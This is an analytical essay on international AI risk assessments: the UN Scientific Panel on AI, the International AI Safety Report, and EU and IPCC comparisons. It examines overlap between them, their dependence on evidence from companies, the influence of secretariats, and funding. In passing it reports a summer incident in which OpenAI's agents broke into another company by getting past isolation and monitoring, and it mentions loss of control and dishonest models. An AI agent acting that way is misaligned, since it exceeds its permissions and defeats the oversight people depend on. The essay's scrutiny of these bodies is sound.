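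The International AI Safety Report lists China among its nominating countries, but not the United States or Russia. Many Americans contributed as individuals, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were among the senior advisers. The list of contributors includes no Russian institution, so the UN Panel's documents are the only evidence of agreement that includes a Russian expert.

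### What the two efforts share

Similar warnings from Bengio's team and the UN Panel are only partly independent, so a minister who counts them as two separate confirmations would overestimate the support for them. Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, two of his senior advisers on the February report, sit on the UN Panel, as does Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the February report's advisory panel.

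The UN Panel also takes some of its arguments from the earlier *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which it cites at least seven times, including for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers. It also adopts the report's idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may act too late and those who act early may choose the wrong measures. The Panel has therefore repeated any mistakes Bengio's team made on these points.

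Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it would have been wasteful for the Panel to ignore a recent review of the same research. The other thirty-six or so members also had a chance to object to the findings of Bengio's team. Their agreement is valuable as peer review, since they mostly read the same studies and found nothing they could not accept. Independent confirmation would need a group with different leaders that started from the original experiments.

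### Evidence from AI companies

When the UN Panel published its Preliminary Report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said in a United Nations release that the realities the report describes were now "independently verified". This overstates what the Panel did, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research, much of which comes from companies that build AI.

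The Panel's account of AI and hacking, for example, draws heavily on Anthropic's announcements about its own model, Mythos. Anthropic's partners can check some of these claims. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, counts its own security fixes, although it worked with Anthropic to find the flaws. In the February report, evidence that state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from security analyses by AI companies, and the concern about biological weapons rests partly on tests that the companies ran before releasing their models. OpenAI holds much of the evidence about what its agents did in the summer, though Hugging Face presumably has records too.

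This dependence could distort the findings in either direction. A company may keep quiet about a dangerous result because it fears lawsuits or a delay, or exaggerate what its model can do because a dangerous model sounds powerful. Some critics suspect another motive. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, told reporters that AI companies were asking for regulation to escape liability for their own actions, according to the Hindustan Times.

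Some company evidence deserves less suspicion than the rest. OpenAI had little to gain from disclosing that its agents had broken into another company, so that admission is more credible than a claim that its safeguards work. A company's statement that its tests could not rule out a danger is harder to judge. It may be a candid admission or an advertisement, and experts can agree on the statement without knowing which it is.

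Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also commented on drafts of the February report. They could correct technical errors that outsiders would miss, but Bengio's team decided which comments to accept. The UN Panel acknowledges that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that outsiders may be able to check some methods of detecting dishonest models only if companies give them deeper access.

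### Which risks should come first

Members of the UN Panel stress different dangers. In an interview with UN News (2026) three months before the Preliminary Report, Mennatallah El-Assady, the Egyptian member, emphasised ethics, trust and the limits of AI models. She suggested watermarking, which marks content as human or AI-generated. The report has a section on how AI content can erode a shared sense of reality, but it mentions watermarking only in passing.

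When the report came out, co-chair Maria Ressa said that risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). Whether a risk is too high depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, so this was her own judgement, not a finding of the Panel.

On 21 September, the members who spoke in New York agreed more on method than on urgency. Joëlle Barral, the French member, who works at Google DeepMind, said scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people had long discussed AI risk as if either everyone would die or it hardly mattered. Bengio also wanted a calm global discussion, but one that included how severe the risks are. Qinghua Lu, the Australian member, said in the Panel's announcement that engineers could build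 on safety practices from aviation and medicine, though these might not be enough for more capable agents.

These remarks are compatible, and all four members could sign the same brief. But the announcement of the brief was more dramatic than Barral's comments. It called the danger from current training methods "insidious and grave" and said the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". The four members came from Canada, the Philippines, France and Australia, so public comments on the same findings from the American, Chinese and Russian members would be better evidence of agreement across rival states.

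The executive summary of the Preliminary Report only partly supports Tucker and colleagues' complaint that the Panel's membership made catastrophic risk too prominent. Its discussion of risk begins with AI-generated images of child abuse, deaths linked to flattering chatbots, and false information. Catastrophe comes next, followed by the unequal distribution of risks between countries. The Panel also writes at length about languages that AI handles badly, citing work by two of its members, Anna Korhonen and Tuka Alhanai. Membership seems to have shaped the report in several directions, as one would expect when forty specialists with different expertise have three months to work.

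The complaint is stronger when one considers the two efforts together. For 2026, Bengio's team narrowed its report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It did so partly to complement the UN Panel, which would consider AI's broader effects. The Panel then chose loss of control for its first brief, although the February report already had a section on it. The choice made sense after the summer's incident. But if both groups keep following the most alarming news, governments will get two assessments of frontier risk and no thorough assessment of the harms that Bengio's team left to the Panel. A second brief on child safety or the environment, which the Panel has listed as possible subjects, would start to fill that gap.

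## What secretariats do and how they can shape a report

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have other jobs and are unpaid for their work on the panel. They met online more than 60 times in three months, and someone had to schedule the meetings, circulate drafts, keep records and compile the text. The panel's Preliminary Report lists 21 people who did such work. They have no authority to tell members what to conclude, but they can affect a report in smaller ways at almost every stage.

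### From booking meetings to writing drafts

Logistics is a secretariat's least substantive task, but it still affects who is heard. For half the year, a video call at nine in the morning in New York starts at nine in the evening in Singapore and eleven at night in Sydney. If the staff always choose that hour to suit their own office, the Australian member will miss more calls than the American ones, and fewer of her objections will reach the text. Deadlines can have a similar effect. If two members are still arguing about a paragraph on the day the report is due, the paragraph will probably go in as it stands or be cut.

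Secretariat staff who raise money learn what donors like to fund, and this can shape the report. Suppose a foundation offers to fund a workshop on child safety and nobody offers to fund one on energy use. The assessment body's members will then hear from more researchers on child safety, and the chapter on that subject will probably be longer and better. The foundation doesn't have to ask for this, and the staff may believe they are only making good use of an offer.

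The choice of reviewers can also shape a report. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues thank 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies for reviewing it. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek, two of the main Chinese developers, which may have declined an invitation. At least five of the 30 organisations, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had a staff member among the report's writers. Such reviewers know the subject well, but they are less likely than outsiders to object to how the report frames it.

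How a secretariat collates review comments can influence which objections get the chair's attention. Suppose ten reviewers in ten countries object to the same paragraph, while one ministry objects to ten different paragraphs. If the staff merge the reviewers' comments into one spreadsheet row but list the ministry's separately, the chair sees one complaint from the reviewers and ten from the ministry. She may then spend most of her time on the ministry's complaints, even though every row is accurate.

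Note-takers also choose how to describe members' views. After the same call, one may write that "members agreed" and another that "several members thought". Few members will check the notes right away, and a month later the notes may be the only record of what the meeting decided.

An editor who shortens a sentence can easily remove its qualifiers. The UN Panel's summary calls methods for controlling AI "lacking", where a chapter calls them "underdeveloped". The Panel's members may have chosen both words themselves, but an editor could make such a change without thinking it altered the meaning.

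Writing the first draft influences a report more than any of these tasks. The drafter decides what a section covers, which studies it relies on and what comes first, and the experts then mostly comment on that draft. A member can correct a sentence in a minute but may need a day to write a missing page, and a professor may not have that time during term.

Summarising a report is also a form of drafting, done mostly by leaving things out. The Preliminary Report's executive summary is three pages long. Whoever condenses the findings to that length can include a warning or leave it in a chapter. Either version may be faithful to the evidence, but the choice matters because many officials will read only the summary.

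Press work can change what most people think a report found, even though it comes after the text is finished. Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of ODET, claimed more than the Panel had when he called the realities in the Preliminary Report "independently verified", and some journalists will have read his words before the Panel's.

### Research on the influence of secretariats

Political scientists have studied these effects mainly in the secretariats of environmental treaties. *Managers of Global Change* (2009), edited by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, compares nine international bureaucracies, including those that serve the treaties on ozone, climate, biodiversity and desertification. The researchers asked the same questions about each body, using interviews and documents. They looked for influence on what people know about a problem, how negotiations run, and what countries can carry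 out.

*Managers of Global Change*, a 2009 book on international environmental bureaucracies, found that secretariats have influence of their own, but how much varied widely, even between offices with similar formal powers. The small ozone secretariat had won governments' trust and could guide them quietly. The climate secretariat was much more constrained, and Per-Olof Busch's chapter on it describes it as being in a "straitjacket".

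Biermann and Siebenhüner attribute the differences partly to subject matter, since governments watch a secretariat more closely when its subject is expensive and politically sensitive. The staff's expertise, leadership and ways of working also mattered a good deal, and formal rules mattered less than one might expect.

The UN Panel's staff may have more influence than their counterparts at the climate treaty, although by the first of these explanations they should have little, because AI is at least as contested a subject as climate. A treaty secretariat serves government delegates, who can ask their ministries to check a doubtful sentence. The Panel's staff serve forty individuals who have no ministries to consult, and no government has to approve the text.

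Interviews are an awkward way to measure this kind of influence. A secretariat that admits to guiding its members may lose the trust that lets it guide them, and members don't like to admit being guided. In 2016, Helge Jörgens, Nina Kolleck and Barbara Saerbeck instead mapped Twitter exchanges about a UN climate programme on gender and found the climate secretariat in a central position. This method doesn't depend on what people will admit, but it shows only that information passed through the secretariat, not that the secretariat changed anyone's mind.

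A better test would compare drafts before and after the staff worked on them, as Mach and colleagues compared IPCC summaries before and after governments did. Researchers would need the working drafts and a record of who changed what.

### Britain's secretariat

The UK government gave its secretariat a broad role in the 2024 procedures for the first International AI Safety Report. The secretariat led the formation of the panel of government nominees, collated the nominees' comments and coordinated edits. It also handled the recruitment of writers and advised the chair on whom to choose.

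The secretariat was also supposed to advise the chair on making the report "suitable for a policy audience". This was its most open-ended duty. A good civil servant will use it to remove jargon, but may also sincerely think that a finding that would annoy ministers is unsuitable for them or needs more context.

The secretariat is now split between two institutions. For the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues list nine staff at the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and five at Mila in Montreal. The institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The department also pays Mila, which a department procurement notice names as the supplier for "Delivery of the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report".

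The British government has more roles in the report than any other. It commissioned the series, has a nominee on the advisory panel, and houses most of the secretariat. Enquiries go to its science ministry, the Crown owns the copyright, and its minister for AI wrote one of the forewords. India's technology minister wrote another, as host of the summit where the report was to appear. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the press release for a November 2025 update, lists one press contact at Mila and one in the British ministry's press office, so questions about the report's independence may be answered by the government that commissioned it.

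Some of these ties matter less than they seem. Crown copyright gives the ministry little power over the text, because the licence lets anyone reuse it. Five of the fourteen staff work at the institute that Bengio founded, so they have at least as much reason to be loyal to him as to the ministry. That makes it harder for the ministry to apply quiet pressure, but it doesn't protect a writer who disagrees with Bengio.

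The UK government claims that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the 2025 report. Nobody has produced evidence against this, but the claim is hard to accept literally, because government nominees and companies commented on the draft and the writers included their feedback "where needed". It would be more accurate to say that governments and companies influenced the content but did not control it.

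Britain had promised to provide the secretariat only until it found a long-term home, but in February 2026 most of the staff were still at the British institute. The delay is understandable, because moving would interrupt an annual report and require another funder. But the institute also tests AI models and publishes its own research, so the longer the secretariat stays there, the more often the report's writers will have to judge work by colleagues of the staff who support them.

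### What states agreed for the UN Panel

Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support to the UN Panel, and not to advise on working procedures or content. He also writes that they were unwilling to leave the Panel's secretariat to ODET and wanted to draw on the wider expertise of the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI.

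The drafts largely support the second claim. An early outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), placed the secretariat inside the UN, "in coordination with UN agencies". The first full draft, in March 2025, named ODET, the ITU and UNESCO as the bodies whose staff would provide the secretariat, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a project that follows digital policy on behalf of civil society groups. The second revision, on 4 June, no longer named them, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The third revision by the United Nations added the working group, which stayed in the final text.

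However, the drafts don't show that states singled out ODET. In CADE's summary, ODET was never going to provide the secretariat alone, and the negotiators removed the ITU and UNESCO at the same time. CADE interprets the change as giving the Secretary-General more flexibility. It may also reflect disagreement over which offices to name, since diplomats who can't agree on a list often leave it out.

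The final resolution gives much less support to the first claim. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" but did not limit that support to administration or logistics. The closest it came to a limit was in another paragraph, which requires candidates to commit to take part in "meeting, drafting and reviewing". The Assembly evidently expected the members to draft, but it did not forbid others to help them.

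Oweke took part in the negotiations, so he probably reports accurately what his side wanted, and possibly what most states wanted. But the negotiators' wishes do not bind ODET, and the text they adopted leaves it a great deal of freedom. A sentence confining staff to administrative support would have settled the matter. Its absence may be another result of the governments' failure to agree on detailed principles, which Oweke describes.

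### Who does the work at the UN Panel

Gill coordinates the secretariat as head of ODET, and eight of his staff work on coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Negotiators removed ODET's name from the resolution, but ODET still got the role. The resolution allows this, since the Assembly left the choice to the Secretary-General, but the result is far from what Oweke says governments intended.

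ODET also has interests of its own. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* lists its functions as including advocating digital cooperation, advising senior UN leaders on technology and supporting the Global Digital Compact. UN ODET's *Who we are* describes part of the office's role as aligning technical mandates with "the strategic priorities of Member States". That is a sensible aim for a UN office, but a scientific panel may sometimes need to report findings that don't fit any member state's priorities. Because ODET supports the Compact, which created the Panel, it also has reason to want the Panel to look successful, and this could make its staff uncomfortable with a report full of open disagreement.

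The Inquirer reported that ODET had also helped to review the candidates for the Panel, and noted an American complaint about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel. Some members may therefore owe their place partly to a favourable review by the office that now arranges their meetings. Only members who hope for another term have a formal reason to please it.

Oweke points out that most of the Panel's members don't know the UN's politics or procedure, and that the Panel has to write its own rules. When a member asks whether the Panel may publish a minority statement, an official is most likely to answer. Oweke also says that UN bodies sometimes give advice based on self-serving interpretations of the rules. A member who is told that something "isn't possible under UN procedure" will often believe it, and may never find out that it was allowed but inconvenient.

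Three people from the United Nations University, a research institution within the UN, help the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with editing and drafting. In a note to the staff list, the Panel explains that they answer to it on the content and language of written outputs and to the university on administration. They must also keep to the timetable of the Panel's secretariat, ODET, and share their work with it, so ODET can see drafts before publication, although it has no right to change them.

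If an ODET official asks a drafter to soften a sentence, this kind of reporting line protects her because she can reply that only the Panel may decide. But it does not make the Panel her employer, and if the university decides whether to renew her contract, she may worry about what it thinks of her work. The note does not specify who assesses her performance. A better reporting line would also not settle the separate dispute over whether experts can remain independent if staff write for them at all.

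The nine rapporteurs may matter as much as the three drafters, though they get less attention. In UN usage, a rapporteur records what a group discusses and reports it back. Three of the nine come from UNESCO, two from the ITU, two from the UN human rights office, and one each from the UN's industrial development organisation and the department that runs peacekeeping. The note about reporting lines covers only the drafters, so readers don't know whether the rapporteurs answer to the Panel, to ODET or to their own agencies.

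The Assembly barred UN employees from joining the Panel, and Oweke says governments wanted to insulate it from the UN. But the rapporteurs are UN employees, and if they do what their title implies, they keep the record of what the members say. Five of the nine rapporteurs work for the ITU or UNESCO, agencies whose names negotiators had removed from the draft.

One criticism of the Preliminary Report is a small sign that the agencies did not get the text they wanted. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report treats existing rules as inadequate instead of building on them, and one of their examples is UNESCO's own recommendation on the ethics of AI. If the three UNESCO rapporteurs had been steering the text towards their employer's work, that recommendation would probably be prominent. The rapporteurs may have had little influence or may just have taken honest notes.

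### Support units at the IPCC

The IPCC has a small central secretariat in Geneva, but most of the staff who help with its reports work elsewhere. Each of its three working groups has a technical support unit, an office of scientists and administrators that serves the group's two co-chairs. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country, and the developed country's government usually hosts the unit and pays for most of it. For the assessment that the working groups published in 2021 and 2022, the main units were in France, Germany and Britain.

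Besides arranging meetings, these units organise the review, track tens of thousands of comments, check the chapters against one another and help prepare the summaries. Katharine Mach and Michael Mastrandrea, who directed the scientific work of the unit for the 2014 report on climate impacts, both helped draft its summary for policymakers. Mach, Mastrandrea and two colleagues also wrote the study of how that summary changed, which is one reason the study is so well informed.

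Listing the two support staff members as authors was the right choice. Both were scientists who helped write the summary and had to defend it before governments. Naming them lets readers judge the staff's role more easily than a general credit for "drafting support" would, because it shows who worked on which text.

In *The IPCC and the Politics of Writing Climate Change* (2024), which draws on interviews and observation, Hannah Hughes treats the support units as one of the groups whose daily work shapes an assessment, alongside governments, elected leaders and authors. This is plausible because the authors are volunteers with university jobs, while the unit's staff work on the assessment full time. Staff who have read every chapter and every comment can often settle a question before the authors have had time to look into it.

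The way the IPCC funds its technical support units creates an inequality between co-chairs. One co-chair's government pays for the unit's staff, who often work at her institution. The other co-chair may live several time zones away and depend on her colleague's staff. No rule gives the first more authority over the text, but she can usually get changes, such as a redrawn figure, made more quickly.

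Relying on one host for staff also lets a single government damage an assessment without changing its text. In February 2025, NASA ended a contract that provided staff for the unit on limiting climate change, whose American co-chair, Katherine Calvin, was NASA's chief scientist. The United States could do this without persuading any other government, which it would have had to do to change the group's outline. A body that relies on one host should have another arrangement ready, and so should the British secretariat.

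### The European Commission as client and secretariat

The European Union's scientific panel, by contrast, mainly advises a regulator, the AI Office, which is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office can ask the panel for advice, for example on how to test a model. The panel has sixty members, according to the Commission's announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

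Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office also provides the panel's secretariat, jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, monitors compliance with the rules of procedure and publishes the panel's opinions. It may withhold material to protect business secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union", a phrase that could be interpreted broadly.

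The Commission also chooses who does the work. After consulting the chair, it picks the members for each task and may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors. The choice of rapporteur can settle much of the outcome. If the Commission wants a cautious opinion on a new model, it can get one by appointing a cautious expert, without interfering in what she writes.

The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members may also start work on their own initiative, including a formal alert that a model poses a serious risk, but they are not paid for it. So an expert with limited time will tend to work on the office's questions first.

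The panel has some independence from its client, the AI Office. A simple majority of members can issue an alert even if the office doesn't want one. If a rapporteur needs information from a company and a third of the members (twenty of sixty) support her, she can ask the office to have the Commission request it. But the office decides whether the request is necessary and can refuse.

This closeness is defensible in a panel that exists to help a regulator, since an adviser who ignored the AI Office's questions would be of little use to it. But it would be a poor model for the UN Panel. A government outside Europe reading an assessment of AI risk needs to know that the writers were free to choose awkward questions, and the European rules don't provide pay for work on questions that experts choose themselves.

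The European panel, however, discloses more about its members than the UN Panel does. The European Commission publishes the biographies and declarations of interest of the panel's sixty members in a single file. Yoshua Bengio sits on both panels. The public can read the declaration he made as an ordinary member of the European panel, but the UN has published none for him as co-chair of the UN Panel.

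### Who pays for the UN Panel

The General Assembly wanted the UN Panel's secretariat to operate "within existing resources", which in practice meant that the Assembly provided no new money. ODET had little money of its own. It has only a handful of secured posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*, and the UN was cutting staff at the time. States wanted to keep outside influence away from the Panel, but their decision not to provide new money left its secretariat looking for donors.

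The secretariat found four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic investor set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The secretariat writes in its acknowledgements that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. This may just be politeness, but if it is true, any large donor could seriously disrupt the Panel by ending its support.

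Tucker and colleagues looked in the Preliminary Report for the amounts, the split between cash and help in kind, and any conditions on the gifts, and found none of these. The difference between cash and help in kind matters. Spain may have paid for part of the Panel's meeting in Madrid, for example, which would give it little influence over the text. A donor that paid the drafters' salaries would be much better placed to influence what they wrote.

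Omitting the amounts also seems inconsistent with the UN General Assembly's resolution. The second revision, in June 2025, only encouraged voluntary contributions. In the final version, states added that these contributions should be "made public in the interest of full transparency". A contribution is the money or service given, and "full transparency" suggests that states expected more than a list of four donors, although the secretariat could argue that naming them was enough.

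None of this shows that a donor influenced the report. Germany has two nationals on the Panel and Japan and Spain have one each, but many countries that gave nothing also have one or two. Tucker and colleagues still find it awkward that a body which warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and companies depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. Tech Policy Press published their article criticising Omidyar's role at the Panel, although it had received Omidyar money too, as it disclosed beneath the article.

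Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced funding. In a pooled fund, donors pay into one account and someone else decides how to spend it, so no donor pays for a particular output. Suppose the Panel had a budget of $4 million, including $1 million from one government for a brief on AI in farming. If that government disliked the brief and stopped paying, the next one on farming would be cancelled, and staff would have a reason to avoid displeasing donors. With a pooled fund, the Panel would lose a quarter of its money but could still choose to write about farming.

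Pooling helps much less if one donor is very large. If the same government gave $3 million of the $4 million, its departure would end most of the work even if the money were pooled. The UN could limit this risk by capping each donor's share and asking for three-year pledges, to match members' terms. A cap might mean refusing money that the Panel needs, which would be hard for ODET because it has so few posts of its own.

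The IPCC has a pooled trust fund that pays for expenses such as meetings and travel for experts from developing countries. But the support units, whose staff work most closely with the text, get most of their funding from their host governments. If the UN Panel can pool only part of its money, it should pool the money for drafters' salaries first.

Another option is to fund the Panel from the UN's regular budget. Every member state pays into it, so the Panel would no longer depend on four donors. But states negotiate that budget, and those that voted against the Panel would get a chance to cut the Panel's funding. The Global Solutions Initiative also reports that the UN's budget advisers had already recommended phasing in money for the Compact. The Panel will probably have to rely on voluntary gifts for the next few years, and the secretariat could at least publish the amount, purpose and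 conditions of each.

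## Whether secretariat drafting undermines independence

Secure funding would not settle whether secretariat staff should write any part of a report that experts sign. The case against it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever writes the first draft largely decides how the final text frames its subject.
2. Secretariats have mandates, budgets and relations with member states to protect, and their drafts reflect this.
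3. Unpaid experts with little time rarely rewrite a draft.
4. So a text that a secretariat drafts carries the secretariat's position under the experts' names.

The argument that secretariat drafting undermines independence works only if all three premises hold for the same passage. A slanted draft does no harm if a member rewrites it, and a draft that nobody rewrites does little harm if its writer had no stake in the subject.

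### How far a first draft fixes the framing

Psychologists have found that an arbitrary starting point can pull people's later judgements towards it, an effect they call anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment in which volunteers watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

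Professional training doesn't remove the anchoring effect. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to sentence an imaginary shoplifter after rolling loaded dice. Those who rolled a total of 3 gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled 9 gave about eight.

Default wording seems to work similarly. In *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules*, Russell Korobkin (1998) had law students advise an imaginary delivery company on a contract. The students valued a term more when the law already supplied it than when the company would have had to bargain for it.

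A first draft probably influences the final text, but these experiments can't show by how much. The participants made quick decisions on their own, whereas the UN Panel's members had weeks to argue with one another. A member who studies AI benchmarks brings her own figures and will notice if a drafter gets them wrong. She is less able to challenge the draft on subjects outside her field, such as where governments and AI companies should hold talks. Few of the forty members appear to specialise in international institutions, and a UN secretariat has the most at stake in the passages on that subject.

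### What a secretariat has to protect

ODET has reason to want the UN to look important in AI, but most findings in the Preliminary Report have no bearing on that interest. Nobody at the UN gains if a drafter changes a finding on a topic such as machine translation into Tigrinya. The agencies that lend staff also have competing interests. The ITU runs its own AI summit, for example, and UNESCO has its own ethics recommendation.

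The staff's interests mostly coincide where the text concerns the UN itself. The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI favours the UN in at least four places. It starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" on risks of this scale, and attributes the idea partly to a report by the UN's own advisory body. It suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help countries pool the resources AI development requires. In a passage on open-source models, it says that bodies like the UN can play "a critical role" in coordinating standards. It also calls a UN-based platform a promising way to host talks between developers, states and scientists.

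Four passages in almost sixty pages are not many, and people who volunteer for a UN panel are likely to think well of the UN anyway. Staff also have a reason to keep their own preferences out of the text. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the report, the head of ODET called the realities in it "impossible to set aside". If a journalist found that his staff had slanted the report, governments could easily dismiss it.

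### Whether busy experts rewrite drafts

Medical journals provide some of the best-documented cases of experts signing what other people wrote. *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (Ross, Hill and colleagues, 2008) examined internal documents, disclosed through lawsuits, about a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. Merck employees or hired writers prepared manuscripts, and the company then recruited academics as authors, often listed first or second. Merck disputed the account.

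The UN Panel differs from the Vioxx case in one important way: its members had their seats before anyone wrote a draft, and no drafter could replace a member who refused to sign. The Vioxx case still shows that respected researchers will sometimes put their names to a text they did little to write. It also shows how hard this is to discover, because journal readers learned of it only after people sued the company.

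The reference list in the Preliminary Report offers some evidence that the Panel's text did not come from one office. It includes the same OECD study of school pupils three times and at least ten other works twice, often in different citation styles. A single drafter would be unlikely to do this, so it looks as though many people compiled their own sections and nobody had time to merge the lists. The list also includes research by Panel members, such as Sonia Livingstone's work on children's digital lives and a paper by Bilal Mateen and colleagues on an AI tool in primary care.

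Members probably supplied much of the material in their own fields, although staff could have looked up the members' papers, and the many people in question could be the three drafters and nine rapporteurs. The claim that experts rarely rewrite drafts is therefore doubtful for the technical chapters. It may still be true of the executive summary and general remarks about governance, which belong to no particular member and someone has to finish as the deadline approaches.

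### What drafting help gives the experts

A secretariat that drafts the text can influence a report even if the members can reject any sentence they dislike, because they can reject only what they notice, and a missing topic is harder to notice than a bad sentence. The Panel says that it had full discretion over the content, and nobody has shown otherwise. But under its standard of broad consensus, a sentence stays if all forty members find it harmless, even if none of them would have written it.

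A better reply is that without staff drafters, Panel members at large companies and well-funded institutes would probably write more of the report, and members with heavy teaching loads and no assistants would write less. Suppose a ten-page chapter takes 100 hours to write and a professor can spare five hours a week. In the twelve weeks before the report is due, she will finish six pages. A colleague with three research assistants can finish the whole chapter and offer to write the next one.

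A panel member's assistant at an AI company might be too kind to the company, just as a drafter from the United Nations University might be too kind to the UN. The Panel has no rule about whom members' assistants answer to. Drafting help from a secretariat can therefore make a part-time panel more independent, provided that the staff write what the members ask for.

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the staff's role as "enabling", including administrative work and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". This wording clearly allows drafting but doesn't specify who may request it. The staff are working for the Panel if forty members agree to ask for a draft on labour markets, but if one co-chair asks, they are working for him, and a member who disagrees with him has to argue against a finished text.

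### Why a position is harder to check than a finding

The sceptic's argument is much stronger for a position paper than for an assessment. When the Panel writes that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, it cites a source. Any reader can check the figure without knowing who drafted the sentence, so a drafter who changed it to 95 percent would be taking a foolish risk.

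A policy position rests partly on values and on guesses about what would work. If a drafter wrote that states should create a UN agency for AI, no reader could find a study that proved the recommendation wrong. It would have authority only because forty experts had considered the question and agreed. If they had merely not objected, readers would wrongly believe that the experts had endorsed it.

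A useful test is to ask what evidence would show each sentence to be false and whether a reader could find that evidence. Common Dreams quotes two consecutive sentences from the Panel's September brief. In the first, the Panel writes that the break-in "exposed failures in several layers at once", including network isolation and monitoring, which investigators can check. In the second, it writes that the incident "illustrates why several layers of safeguards need to be combined". Most engineers would agree, but whether they "need to be" combined also depends on what the extra layers cost and how much risk a company may impose on others.

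The test works badly for omissions, because every sentence in a chapter can be true while the choice of sentences favours one conclusion. The Preliminary Report's treatment of existing AI rules, which Tucker and colleagues criticise as too dismissive, may be an example. If existing rules look inadequate, a new global forum looks more necessary. A UN official might welcome that impression, but so might an AI researcher who thinks the rules really are inadequate. Tucker and colleagues present this as a flaw in the report's method and do not claim that the secretariat caused it.

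### A UN platform as "one promising option"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closest to a UN position in its chapter on governance. It lists places where AI developers, states and scientists already talk, describes each as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and then writes that a UN-based platform "is also one promising option" for continuous talks that include every country. It cites no study for the UN option and does not discuss what another host, such as the OECD, would do better or worse.

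The passage gives mixed evidence about who drafted it. The list of venues includes the AI Journey Conference, which Sberbank organises. A UN official would be less likely to think of it than Andrei Neznamov, the Panel's Russian member, who works at the bank. The list also includes the ITU's AI for Good summit, which two of the rapporteurs would know well. It omits the Global Dialogue, a UN forum that opened five days after publication and that ODET had good reason to advertise. The cautious wording about the UN ("also", "one", "complementary") could come from a tactful official or from experts who reached a compromise.

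Uncited advice is not a sign of UN drafting either. In the same chapter, the Panel writes, without citing a source, that a balanced approach would combine binding laws with voluntary measures such as codes of ethics. ODET has no obvious interest in that advice. The members, or whoever wrote for them, seem to have slipped into giving advice more than once.

The sentence is therefore weak evidence about who originated it. Suppose a reader initially sees a 30 percent chance that staff originated the Panel's remarks on international forums. She also assumes that staff would praise a UN platform 80 percent of the time, and that experts who had volunteered for a UN panel would do so 50 percent of the time. After reading the sentence, she should raise her estimate to about 41 percent. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result, because many independent experts would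 also have written the sentence.

A version history would be of limited use, because whichever of the three drafters typed the sentence might have been recording what a member had just proposed. The notes of the discussion would be more useful, particularly if they recorded who first suggested a UN platform, whether anyone proposed an alternative and what the objections were. It would count against the staff if the sentence first appeared after the last discussion of the chapter and no member had asked for it.

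The Panel could also hold a private vote of its members on the sentence now. If thirty-five of the forty said they agreed with it and could give reasons, it would matter little who had suggested it. If most couldn't remember it, the next annual report should leave it out.

### Precaution and a same-day endorsement

The September brief reportedly invokes the precautionary principle. Under the version that countries adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment.

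The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't use the term "precautionary principle" in its announcement of the brief or on the brief's web page, but it accepts part of the reasoning behind it. In the announcement, the Panel declines to treat uncertainty about severe loss of control as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. A government that opposed all regulation of AI could accept this, because it is a point about evidence. The precautionary principle goes further because it is about what a government should do while it is uncertain.

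A reference to the precautionary principle can be a finding or a position, depending on the sentence it appears in. "Regulators of several hazardous technologies apply the precautionary principle" is a finding that a reader can check. "A government that applies the principle would require stronger safeguards before release" is close to a finding, because it leaves the government to choose which principle to apply. "Governments should apply the principle to AI agents" is a position. Research can establish how severe a harm might be and how little anyone knows about its likelihood, but not how much a country should give up to avoid it.

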